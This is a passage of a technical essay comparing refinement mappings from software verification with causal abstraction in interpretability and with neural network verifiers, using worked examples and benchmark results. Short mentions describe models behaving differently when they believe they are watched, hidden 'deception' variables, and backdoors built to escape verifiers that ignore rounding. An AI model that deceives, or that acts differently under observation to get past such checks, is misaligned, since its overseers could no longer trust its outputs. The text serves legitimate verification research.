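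Korznikov and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting activations. Their results imply that cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 without increasing the loss requires making the layer only about 2.3 times as wide. This estimate comes from 35 very small models, so it may not hold for large ones.

There is evidence that networks work around the boundaries. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a reserved set of neurons in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the rest of the model depended on them. A little retraining repaired most of the general damage. Even after the model had also trained on two virology examples, its loss remained 0.18 higher on virology and only 0.03 higher on general text. The boundary affected where the model learned virology but did not keep other functions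 out of the reserved neurons. The low leakage that Shilov and colleagues measured suggests that better training can reduce this problem, at least in small models.

### A clear circuit without a guarantee

All these methods still minimise an average loss, so they give no part a contract unless developers also train toward a formal property.

One circuit that Gao and colleagues studied determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later attention head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets in 20 tokens, for an average of 0.1, and a simple list of the same length has one, for an average of 0.05. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average also falls to 0.05, and the circuit can no longer distinguish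 it from the simple list.

The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Similarly capable dense models failed in the same way. The circuit also suggests terms a contract would need, such as a limit on the list's length and a ban on stray brackets earlier in the text. To prove that contract, a verifier would still have to bound the effects of everything else connected to the circuit. The circuit's six main channels alone have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

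## Refinement mappings and causal abstraction compared

Researchers explained the bracket circuit as a short procedure. Software engineers make the same kind of claim when they say a complicated program implements a simple description, and they have had a way to prove such claims since 1972. Interpretability researchers use a related method called causal abstraction, in which they change a network's activations and check whether a simpler algorithm predicts the effect.

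### A queue in a circular buffer

A queue returns items in the order they arrived. A program can store a queue in an array a of fixed size N, along with the position h of the oldest item and the number n of items. The items can wrap around from the end of the array to the start, so programmers call this a circular buffer.

People who use the queue think of a list and don't need to know about h. Hoare connected the two views with an abstraction function, which takes the stored data and returns the object they represent. For the circular buffer it is:

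A(a, h, n) = ⟨a[h], a[(h + 1) mod N], …, a[(h + n − 1) mod N]⟩

Here "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Suppose N = 4, the array contains 7, an unused entry, 3 and 5, and h = 2 and n = 3. Then A returns ⟨3, 5, 7⟩. The code for adding an item x is:

```
a[(h + n) mod N] := x
n := n + 1
```

To add 9, the code writes to position (2 + 3) mod 4 = 1. The array now contains 7, 9, 3, 5, and A returns ⟨3, 5, 7, 9⟩.

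We need the precondition n < N to prove this operation correct for every buffer. The current items occupy positions h to h + n − 1, which are all fewer than N places before h + n, so the code overwrites none of them. The new list is therefore the old list followed by x. In a full buffer, (h + n) mod N equals h, and the code would overwrite the oldest item.

We can picture the proof as a square with buffers along the bottom and lists along the top. Starting from a buffer at the bottom left, we can go up by applying A and then right by appending x to the list. Or we can go right by running the code and then up by applying A. The operation is correct if both routes always lead to the same list:

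A(add(s, x)) = append(A(s), x)

Mathematicians say that such a square commutes. Many buffers can represent the same list, and A discards the differences between them. Once every operation has a commuting square, programmers can reason about lists without considering the buffer.

### Refinement mappings

*The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988; journal version 1991) extended this idea to systems that keep running, such as clocks and communication protocols. The paper describes a system by its possible sequences of states. Users can see part of each state, and the specification mentions the rest only to help describe the visible part. An implementation is correct if the specification allows everything that users could see it do.

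A refinement mapping is a function f from the implementation's states to the specification's states that meets four conditions:

- **Visible state:** f leaves the part that users can see unchanged.
- **Start:** f takes every initial state to an initial state.
- **Steps:** f takes every step of the implementation to a step that the specification allows, or to no change at all.
- **Other requirements:** f takes every complete run to one that meets the specification's remaining demands, usually that something eventually happens.

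The condition on steps is the commuting square again. The first three conditions concern only single states and steps, so checking them doesn't require reasoning about whole histories.

*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes a system that receives integers and displays the average so far after each one. One version stores the count and sum of the numbers received, and another stores the whole sequence. After 3 and −2, both display ½. A refinement mapping shows that the sequence version implements the totals version by setting the count to the sequence's length and the sum to the sum of its entries. The mapping leaves out a new number that is waiting to be processed, because the totals version updates its totals only when it displays a result.

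The mapping has to work only for states the system can reach. Lamport and Merz warn that the proof fails without an invariant, because the code for a single step doesn't rule out a sequence containing something that isn't a number.

### History and prophecy

No mapping exists in the opposite direction, although the two versions display the same averages. A count of 2 and a sum of 1 could come from 3 and −2 or from 0 and 1, so the totals do not determine the sequence. Engineers solve this by adding a history variable to the totals version. It records the inputs without changing the system's behavior, so the mapping can use it to recover the sequence.

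A mapping can also fail to exist because the specification makes a choice earlier than the implementation does. Abadi and Lamport describe two systems that display ten arbitrary values one at a time. The specification chooses all ten before displaying any, while the implementation chooses each value as it displays it. Users cannot tell the difference, but at the start the specification's state contains ten values that the implementation has not yet chosen. According to Lamport's note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Jim Saxe had found a simple example in which history variables were not enough.

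Abadi and Lamport's solution was to add a prophecy variable, whose value fixes in advance a choice that the implementation makes later. The value can be any of the possible choices, so adding the variable rules out no visible behaviour. Prophecy variables can also add steps in which nothing else changes, when the specification takes more steps than the implementation.

Their completeness theorem states that if an implementation is correct, adding history and prophecy variables to it always makes a refinement mapping possible, under three assumptions:

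- The implementation's demands about what eventually happens do not rule out any finite sequence of steps that its ordinary rules allow.
- Any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for the specification's hidden state.
- If the specification forbids a complete run, one can tell this from the visible part of the run and some finite portion of the whole.

The theorem does not make the mapping easy to find. Lamport and Merz admit that they could never define the original prophecy variables for realistic examples. Their simpler kind of prophecy variable predicts which of several actions will come next. Suppose the averaging system can also discard a number before using it. A prophecy variable predicts "do" or "undo" for each number, and when it predicts "undo", the mapping treats the number as if it had never arrived.

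They also describe a later completeness theorem that needs much weaker assumptions. Its proof uses a constant that predicts the system's entire future. They note that this "defeats the purpose of refinement mappings", because the proof has to deal with whole histories again.

### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain causal abstraction with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Their hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, and then adds z. To test it, they choose a group of activations, L, that might hold the partial sum x + y, and carry out an interchange intervention:

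1. Run the network on a "source" input and record L.
2. Run it on a "base" input, but replace L with the recorded values.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, giving it the partial sum from the source.
4. Compare the two outputs.

In their example, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the network should too. But this pair of inputs cannot show which two digits L has added, because each digit in the source is 3 higher than in the base. A source of (2, 5, 9) does distinguish them:

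| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 16 |

There are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs of base and source inputs. If the outputs agree for every pair, and a similar test succeeds for the activations that hold z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Passing these tests is stronger evidence than being able to predict x + y from L, because a network can contain information it never uses.

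For larger networks, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (swaps tested)

The partial sum may also lie along directions in the activations that don't coincide with individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which handles this by rotating the activations, swapping some of the new coordinates and rotating back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

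*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) applied this search to GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. The search located the three numbers separately up to the fourth of the model's 12 layers, but found only their total by layer 11. In between, every partial sum matched the model only some of the time. The best match was x + y, probably because the model processes its input from left to right, so z is not available when it processes y.

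An algorithm that adds all three numbers at once scored 100% at every layer, but it has no intermediate step that could be wrong. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also count how many inputs an explanation covers. They combined several algorithms so that an explanation could use different partial sums for different inputs, and no partial sum for some. The more accurate they required the explanation to be, the fewer inputs it covered.

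Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces values inside a network with others that should not change its output. If L holds only x + y, replacing its value in a run on (1, 2, 3) with its value from a run on (0, 3, 8) should leave the output at 6, because both partial sums are 3. Researchers make many such replacements at once and measure how much the network's performance falls. Geiger (2025) describes causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and several other methods in the common language of causal abstraction.

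### The same square with different evidence

In its exact form, causal abstraction also requires a commuting square. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) puts the condition this way: changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must be equivalent to translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In practice, however, researchers usually have much weaker evidence for their square than engineers have for theirs:

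| | Refinement mapping | Causal abstraction in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases covered** | Every reachable state | A sample of swaps |
| **Match required** | Exact | A high percentage |
| **Source of the mapping** | An engineer writes it | Training often finds it |
| **Simpler description** | Fixed before the proof | Sometimes revised to fit the network |
| **Combining results** | Mappings can be chained | High scores for parts may not give a high score for the whole |

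The number of cases matters most for a guarantee. A million swaps cover every case for three digits, but three two-digit numbers would need a trillion. A construction in the discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows why a sample is not enough. Any model that matches an algorithm on inputs 1 to n can be changed to give a wrong output whenever the input is greater than n. The two models are identical on every tested input, but the algorithm no longer describes the changed one.

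Causal abstraction is stricter than refinement in one respect. A refinement proof need not cover states that the system never reaches, whereas an experimenter who swaps activations often creates such a state on purpose. If L comes from (4, 5, 6) and the other activations come from (1, 2, 3), the network may be in a state that no real input produces. Testing such states helps show how the network works, but a network could fail the test and still add correctly on every input.

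Finding the mapping by training is not a weakness in itself. If a computer found a refinement mapping, the proof would be just as good, because the proof checks the mapping independently. Researchers also don't always adjust the algorithm afterwards; in their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues took the algorithm from the rules that had generated the data set.

Refinement mappings combine easily because they are exact. If f maps machine code to a program and g maps that program to its specification, applying f followed by g maps the machine code to the specification. Engineers can therefore prove a system correct one level at a time, just as assume-guarantee rules let them prove it one part at a time.

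### When the mapping does the computing

A flexible mapping can make a network appear to contain a step that it never performs. Suppose one layer holds x, y and z separately, and the next neuron adds all three at once. The network never computes x + y as a separate step, but we can rotate the first two activations to get coordinates proportional to x + y and x − y. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the sum is 3 and the difference is −1. Now replace the sum with 7, from the source input (2, 5, 9). Rotating back gives x = 3 and y = 4, and the network outputs 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which matches the result of an algorithm that adds x and y first, then z. This holds for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%, even though only the mapping computes x + y separately.

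A rotation can supply only simple calculations like this one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, it can match essentially any network to any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem concerns swaps of values that real inputs produce, and makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
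- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Because no layer loses information about the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can itself compute the algorithm's variables from a layer's activations. After a swap, it can set those activations to values that make the later layers produce the required answer.

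Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. In one task, a language model had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a nonlinear mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights on swaps held out from the mapping's training. These models could not do the task at all, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem's assumptions do not hold.

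Training did not always find a good match. On a task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, one algorithm copied the first vector before computing the answer. Its IIA stayed at about 50% even with nonlinear mappings, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the mappings were too small. They also stress that their theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, and that finding it could require extreme overfitting. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against a mapping that researchers learned from limited data and tested on new inputs. The perfect scores on random language models are a more direct warning, because those mappings achieved them on new inputs.

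The non-linear representation dilemma concerns how complex a mapping researchers should allow between a network and an algorithm. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss information that the network stores non-linearly. If they allow any mapping, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score. They have no agreed way to choose a level of complexity in between.

### Why engineers can tolerate powerful mappings

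Refinement mappings can involve a lot of computation too. The sequence version of the averaging system never stores a sum, so the mapping has to add up the entries. Abadi and Lamport's completeness theorem implies that, under its assumptions, two systems with the same visible behaviour can each be shown to implement the other, however different they are inside.

This causes no trouble in software because the proof is meant to establish only what users will see. The specification's hidden state is a convenience, so an engineer who has proved that the displayed averages are correct doesn't care whether the program really stores a sum. Interpretability researchers usually do care about such details because they are trying to discover the internal steps.

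How much Sutter and colleagues' result undermines verification therefore depends on the property being verified. To prove something about a network's outputs, a verifier could use any mapping that made the proof work for every permitted input, although a mapping as complicated as the network would save no effort. But enumerative safety relies on a claim about what the model represents internally. If any mapping is allowed, researchers could find a "deception" variable in almost any network, or explain the same network without one.

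### Restricting the mapping

Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem for physical objects in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton under a loose enough mapping. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that Sutter and colleagues' theorem has the same consequence for networks and algorithms if the mapping is unconstrained. It notes that even multilayer reversible networks could not learn some of the required mappings, and considers whether to allow only a narrower class of mappings.

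The strictest option, swapping individual neurons without any rotation, generally gave the lowest scores in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that researchers usually consider it too restrictive. It is more attractive if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function.

Linear mappings are a common compromise, and some evidence suggests they detect what a network has learned. In a language model with 410 million weights, they came close to a perfect match only late in training, roughly when the model began to succeed at the task. An eight-layer nonlinear mapping matched almost perfectly from the start of training. A random network is therefore a useful control, as it was for learned masks, but it would not reveal every error. A trained adder could store x, y and z neatly enough for a rotation to add two of them, while a random network might not.

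Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using linguistic theory to decide which mappings to allow. Rules about how words change their form or depend on one another would limit the candidate mappings before the search began. This would bring causal abstraction closer to software practice, where engineers settle the description first, but it would help only with tasks for which such a theory exists.

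### Checking the steps as well as the answer

IIA compares only final outputs, so an explanation can score well even if it describes the intermediate steps incorrectly. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, addressed this with two functions from abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that replaces exact values with simpler descriptions. Their abstraction function α turns a network's activations into symbols, such as a list of clauses. Their concretization function γ turns symbols back into activations that the network can use. They point out that causal abstraction has a counterpart to α but, in practice, lacks one for γ. They add that causal scrubbing has no α, though it does have something like γ.

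They divide the network into components that run one after another, and write an interpretable program with a matching component for each. The program is a valid interpretation if it satisfies four axioms, each with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution:

1. **Prefix equivalence:** the program's first i components produce the same symbols as α applied to the network's activations at that point.
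2. **Component equivalence:** the program's component i, given symbols taken from the network just before that step, produces the symbols that α finds just after it.
3. **Prefix replaceability:** replacing the network's first i components with the program's, using γ to translate back, leaves the final output unchanged.
4. **Component replaceability:** replacing only component i leaves the final output unchanged.

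Component equivalence is Hoare's commuting square with a permitted error rate.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT problems. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula such as "(p or q) and (q or not r)" true. On formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, the model was right 99.76% of the time.

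According to their interpretation, the first layer reads the clauses. In the second, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments, out of the 32 possible, make true. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model outputs "satisfiable". They described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists assignments for each neuron, any of which should activate it. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active.

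| Component of the interpretation | Wrong about the network's next state | Changes the final answer when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | under 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Evaluating them, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Evaluating them, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Combining the results | 0.4% | 0.4% |

(All figures are upper limits with 95% confidence.)

The simple lists were much worse at predicting which neurons would be active, but they preserved the final answer better. Someone who tested only the outputs would have preferred the less accurate account of the network's internal state.

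The results also depend on what counts as the same state. The error for reading clauses was near zero only because the researchers treated "p or q" and "q or p" as equal; it was 85% when they required the right order. In a second study, they tested the published explanation of the network that learned modular addition. The explanation matched perfectly when they ignored differences that had no later effect, but one of its steps failed completely when they compared values rounded to one decimal place. Ignoring harmless differences is reasonable, as when two circular buffers represent the same queue, but it makes the test less able to detect mistakes about the internal steps.

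### How small errors add up

An interpretation whose components are all accurate can still be wrong as a whole. Suppose it has 100 components, and each is wrong about its own step on 1% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all 100 components are right on only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of inputs. If each component fails on a different 1%, every input produces an error in one of them. In general, if n components each have error rate ε, the only guarantee is that the whole is wrong on at most a fraction nε of inputs, which is uninformative once nε reaches 1.

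Replacing components one at a time can hide even larger errors. Suppose two layers each add the same "yes" signal to the residual stream, and the model answers "yes" if it receives at least one of them. An interpretation that wrongly describes both layers as doing nothing passes the component replaceability test perfectly, because the remaining layer supplies the signal each time. Replacing both layers together turns every "yes" into "no". Self-repair after ablation could hide errors in the same way. Prefix replaceability would reveal the error, and so would component equivalence if α recorded the signal.

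Errors can also shrink when components are combined. In the 2-SAT model, replacing the first component changed 4.2% of answers, but replacing the first two together changed only 1.3% with the decision trees and 0.3% with the simple lists. Nobody could have predicted this from the separate scores, which is why Palumbo and colleagues require tests of the combined components. Researchers have to repeat those tests whenever a component changes, whereas a programmer who replaces the circular buffer has to prove only that the new code meets the queue's specification.

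Exact proofs avoid the problem because their error rate is zero, and multiplying it by n still gives zero. Sampling cannot establish a rate of zero unless it covers every input. In tests on about 80,000 formulas, the interpretation produced no errors in parsing clauses, but that result is still consistent with an error rate of almost 4 in 100,000.

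## What can be specified and proved about a trained network

To prove that a network never makes a certain mistake, a tool has to cover every permitted input at once. Neural network verifiers do this by calculating with ranges of numbers instead of single values. They need the weights and a property to prove, but no modules and no explanation of how the network works.

The property usually has the same form as a Hoare triple. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as:

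for every input x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

Here f is the network, P describes a region of inputs, and Q describes the acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to prove that f maps every input in P to an output that satisfies Q, or to find a counterexample.

### Bounds for a network with two neurons per layer

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a network takes one number x between 0 and 1, and its first layer computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 1 − x). Every later layer computes:

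- a′ = max(0, 2a + b − 1)
- b′ = max(0, a + 2b − 1)

In the first layer a + b = 1, so 2a + b − 1 = a and a + 2b − 1 = b. The later layers therefore leave a and b unchanged, and no neuron exceeds 1. But interval arithmetic uses only the fact that a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Those ranges include a = b = 1, which no input produces, so the upper bound for a′ is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
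|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True maximum** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Interval bound** | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 9,842 |

Suppose we want to prove that a never exceeds 1.5 in the last layer. With two layers, we can prove this by splitting the range of x in half. If x is at most 0.5, then a is at most 0.5 and b at most 1, so a′ is at most 1. If x is at least 0.5, then a is at most 1 and b at most 0.5, so a′ is at most 1.5. Each further layer roughly triples the number of pieces we need, and ten layers need 19,682 equal pieces.

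Better verifiers bound each neuron with linear expressions in the inputs. Here they record a = x and b = 1 − x and compute the second layer's total as 2x + (1 − x) − 1 = x, so the bounds stay exact at any depth. Errors return when a neuron's total z can be either positive or negative, because the neuron's output max(0, z), a function called ReLU, bends at z = 0. If z lies between −1 and 1, the best linear upper bound is (z + 1)/2, which allows 0.5 at z = 0, where the neuron outputs 0. A verifier can remove this error by treating z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases, but n such neurons may require 2ⁿ cases. As with state explosion, the worst case is intractable, and the method's practical usefulness depends on how often that case occurs.

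### Aircraft and photographs

The oldest benchmark for these tools is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks were also used to infer contracts. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs that correspond to advice such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Engineers who had designed the system wrote the properties to be verified. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

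These properties give 186 checks. When researchers introduced them, the checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. In those 47 cases either the network or the property is wrong, and someone who knows the system has to decide which. This is how a specification from outside the program is supposed to work, and the checks did not require anyone to divide the networks into modules.

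Engineers could write these properties because each input is a physical measurement. For photographs, researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which requires that small changes to an input x cause only small changes to the output:

for every x̂, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

For a classifier, the requirement is usually that the predicted class stays the same. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If each number may rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, the region contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. That is far more than anyone could test, but a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. A robustness requirement also needs no definition of a cat, because it is stated relative to one labelled photograph of a cat. The proof therefore guarantees nothing about a different photograph of the same cat.

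### The largest networks in the 2025 competition

The competition tested seven tools on 25 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting into cases. These are some of its results:

| Benchmark | Weights in the largest network | What the property concerns | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all pixels of a photograph | 18 of 18 |
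| cGAN | 68 million | Estimating the distance to a car in a generated image | 21 of 21 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Small changes to an image | 175 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | Small changes to an image | 125 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice to aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Recognising rephrased questions | 1,080 of 1,080 |

("Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.)

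A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the transformers, but some of its properties involve changing only a single pixel. The transformers are harder partly because attention involves more kinds of nonlinear calculation than ReLU does. The benchmark's designers had also removed the cases that a simpler method could prove easily, so the score of 125 out of 200 covers only the harder cases.

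However, the designers had simplified the transformers by replacing the usual normalization, which links all the directions of the residual stream, with batch normalization, which uses fixed numbers after training. Qwen3-8B lacks this simplification and has about 100,000 times as many weights.

The verifiers make mistakes too. One benchmark consists of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any proof a verifier reports on it is wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team built the benchmark. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 false proofs, and CORA reported 18. Some verifiers can produce a certificate that a smaller program can check, much as Rocq's kernel checks Claude's proofs about libraries. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

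Rounding causes another problem, which Cordeiro and colleagues call part of the implementation gap. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸, so (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ comes out as 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 comes out as 1. Parallel hardware can change the order of additions, and the competition's organisers saw counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. Researchers have also built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

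### What property languages can express

Most verifiers read properties in a language called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues, several of whom build these tools, found it badly inadequate. The robustness formula takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The language could not mention two networks at once or refer to hidden neurons, and it had no formal definition of what its statements meant.

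Matthew Daggitt announced a second version of VNN-LIB on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines its grammar and meaning precisely and formalises both in the proof assistant Agda. A property can now involve several copies of a network. For example, it can require that a credit score never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same.

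A property can also refer to hidden layers. Because VNN-LIB 2.0 allows weighted sums, an engineer could limit the signal along one direction of the residual stream, and a contract between layers would need conditions of this kind. The specification language is therefore no longer the main obstacle to writing such contracts, but the engineer would still have to know which direction matters and what signal along it the later layers depend on.

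Everything in these languages is an array of numbers, whereas people care about aircraft, pedestrians and sentences. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap. In their account, a program s converts a real object into numbers with a function e, runs the network f, and converts the result back with a function u. A proof about the program then has three steps:

1. The network f has some numerical property.
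2. Any network with that property gives correct answers about the real objects once e and u are added.
3. Any component that gives such answers makes the whole program correct.

Suppose an input can be "yes" or "no", encoded as 1 or 0. Checking each value separately is accurate, but the number of cases doubles with every such input. Engineers therefore tend to let the input take any value from 0 to 1. A proof that the property holds over this whole range covers both real values, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not reveal a real failure, because no real input has that value.

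A more serious difficulty arises when nobody can write down e. For a street with a pedestrian, e would have to describe how the weather, the camera and the pedestrian's coat affect the pixels. The second step cannot begin without e, so researchers commonly use small regions around each training image instead, which means they are again checking robustness.

The cGAN benchmark adds a second network that generates a picture of a car from a requested distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the estimated distance matches the requested one, so the property is now about distance, as an engineer would want. Of the 21 checks, 9 ended in proofs and 12 in counterexamples. A proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, and real cars may look different.

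*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a more general approach in which a logical specification can contain neural networks. For example, a rule about stop signs could use a trained sign detector to define "stop sign". Such specifications can express many more properties, but mistakes in the detector become mistakes in the specification.

### The missing specification of honesty

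A specification of honesty has to compare what a model asserts with what it represents internally as true. Comparing its answers with the facts would test accuracy instead, because an honest model can be mistaken. The specification therefore requires a definition of what a text asserts, which no property language has, and a way to read from the model's activations what it represents as true.

Researchers could write the second part in VNN-LIB 2.0 if they knew which activations to name. But with a flexible enough mapping, they can find a "belief" variable in almost any network, so a proof about such a variable would be only as good as the evidence that the model uses it as a belief.

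Narrower properties are more practical. The safeNLP benchmark includes a small network that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully, as EU law requires. For each question, the designers generated rephrasings, turned each one into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. The property requires the network to classify every point in the box as such a question. A companion network does the same for medical questions.

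Across both networks, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of these properties and found counterexamples to 647. Because of the embedding gap, a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a rephrasing that the designers did not think of may fall outside the box that a proof covers. The proofs also do not cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers or what the chatbot then says.

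Another partial substitute is consistency between two runs. An engineer could require two copies of a network to give the same answer when only one copy's prompt suggests that someone is watching. This property can be stated without defining truth and would rule out one important kind of deception, but a model that told the same lie in both cases would still satisfy it.

### Smaller networks and cuts between layers

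When a network is too large to verify directly, researchers can try to verify a smaller one in its place. In 2020, Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Guy Katz proposed merging neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output stays under a limit, so does the original's.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a network computes:

- p = max(0, 3x₁ + x₂)
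- q = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)
- y = p + 2q

Raising p or q can only raise y, so we can merge them. The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights, which gives m = max(0, 3x₁ + 2x₂) and y′ = 3m. Since m is at least as large as both p and q, y′ is at least as large as y. y′ is at most 15, which proves that y never exceeds 20.

If the limit were 12, the smaller network would violate it at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y′ is 15. The original network gives only 10 there, so the counterexample doesn't apply to it, and the method splits the merged neuron and tries again. The merged neurons need not mean anything, since the proof requires only the inequality. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, a later paper by Elboher, Isac and colleagues, divides the certificate in a similar way, separating the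 proof that the smaller network is correct from the proof that it bounds the original.

A second method cuts the network between layers and uses assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* introduced CoVeNN, a tool that generates the contract at each cut. In the paper's example, a sound but loose calculation shows that two neurons at the cut stay within ±5 and ±10. On sampled inputs, they reach only ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN tries to prove ranges in between, ±3 and ±5, with an ordinary verifier. That attempt fails, but the bounds the verifier computes prove that the neurons stay within ±4 and ±7. These ranges are narrow enough to prove the property for the second half of the network.

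CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 robustness properties, compared with 14 for the better of two ordinary verifiers, which often ran out of graphics memory. It divided the largest network, which had 110 convolutional layers, into three pieces. Division worked much better here than Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke found it did for software, perhaps partly because the fixed order of the layers rules out circular assumptions.

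It is also evidence against the premise that usable interfaces come from design, at least for interfaces that only have to support one proof, because nobody chose what the neurons at the cut would represent. However, developers did arrange the layers, and the contract is a list of numerical ranges that may have to change for the next image.

Ranges can also be the wrong kind of contract. In the network with two neurons per layer, cutting between layers and recording only ranges would give the bound of 9,842 again. The contract "a and b are at least 0 and add up to 1" solves the problem completely, because each layer preserves it, which can be proved in one line of algebra. An algorithm that considers only ranges cannot find this contract.

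### The network as one component

The opposite approach is to leave the network whole and prove properties of the system around it. In 2018, Corina Păsăreanu, Divya Gopinath and Huafeng Yu proposed deriving the network's contract from what the rest of the system needs from it.

For example, suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop and brakes when its network estimates that an obstacle is 30 metres away. The car stops in time if the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 5 metres. Underestimates are harmless here because they only make the car brake early. This contract is far simpler than the network, and engineers can derive it without looking at the network's weights.

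*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) supports this division with a specification language called Vehicle. Vehicle can turn one specification into a loss function for training, a query for a neural network verifier, and code for a theorem prover that handles the rest of the system. This removes the risk that the two proofs use different versions of the contract.

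It does not make the contract provable for a camera system, because checking the 5-metre limit would require the true distance for every possible image, which is the embedding gap again. When the network's inputs are measurements, as in ACAS Xu, the method can give a complete proof.

*ScenicProver* (2025) accepts weaker evidence, which shows with a stated level of confidence that a contract holds with a stated probability. When the evidence for two contracts is independent, their confidence levels multiply. Two contracts at 95% confidence give about 90% together, and ten give about 60%, so a system with many such parts needs very strong evidence for each.

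### Whether understanding makes proofs shorter

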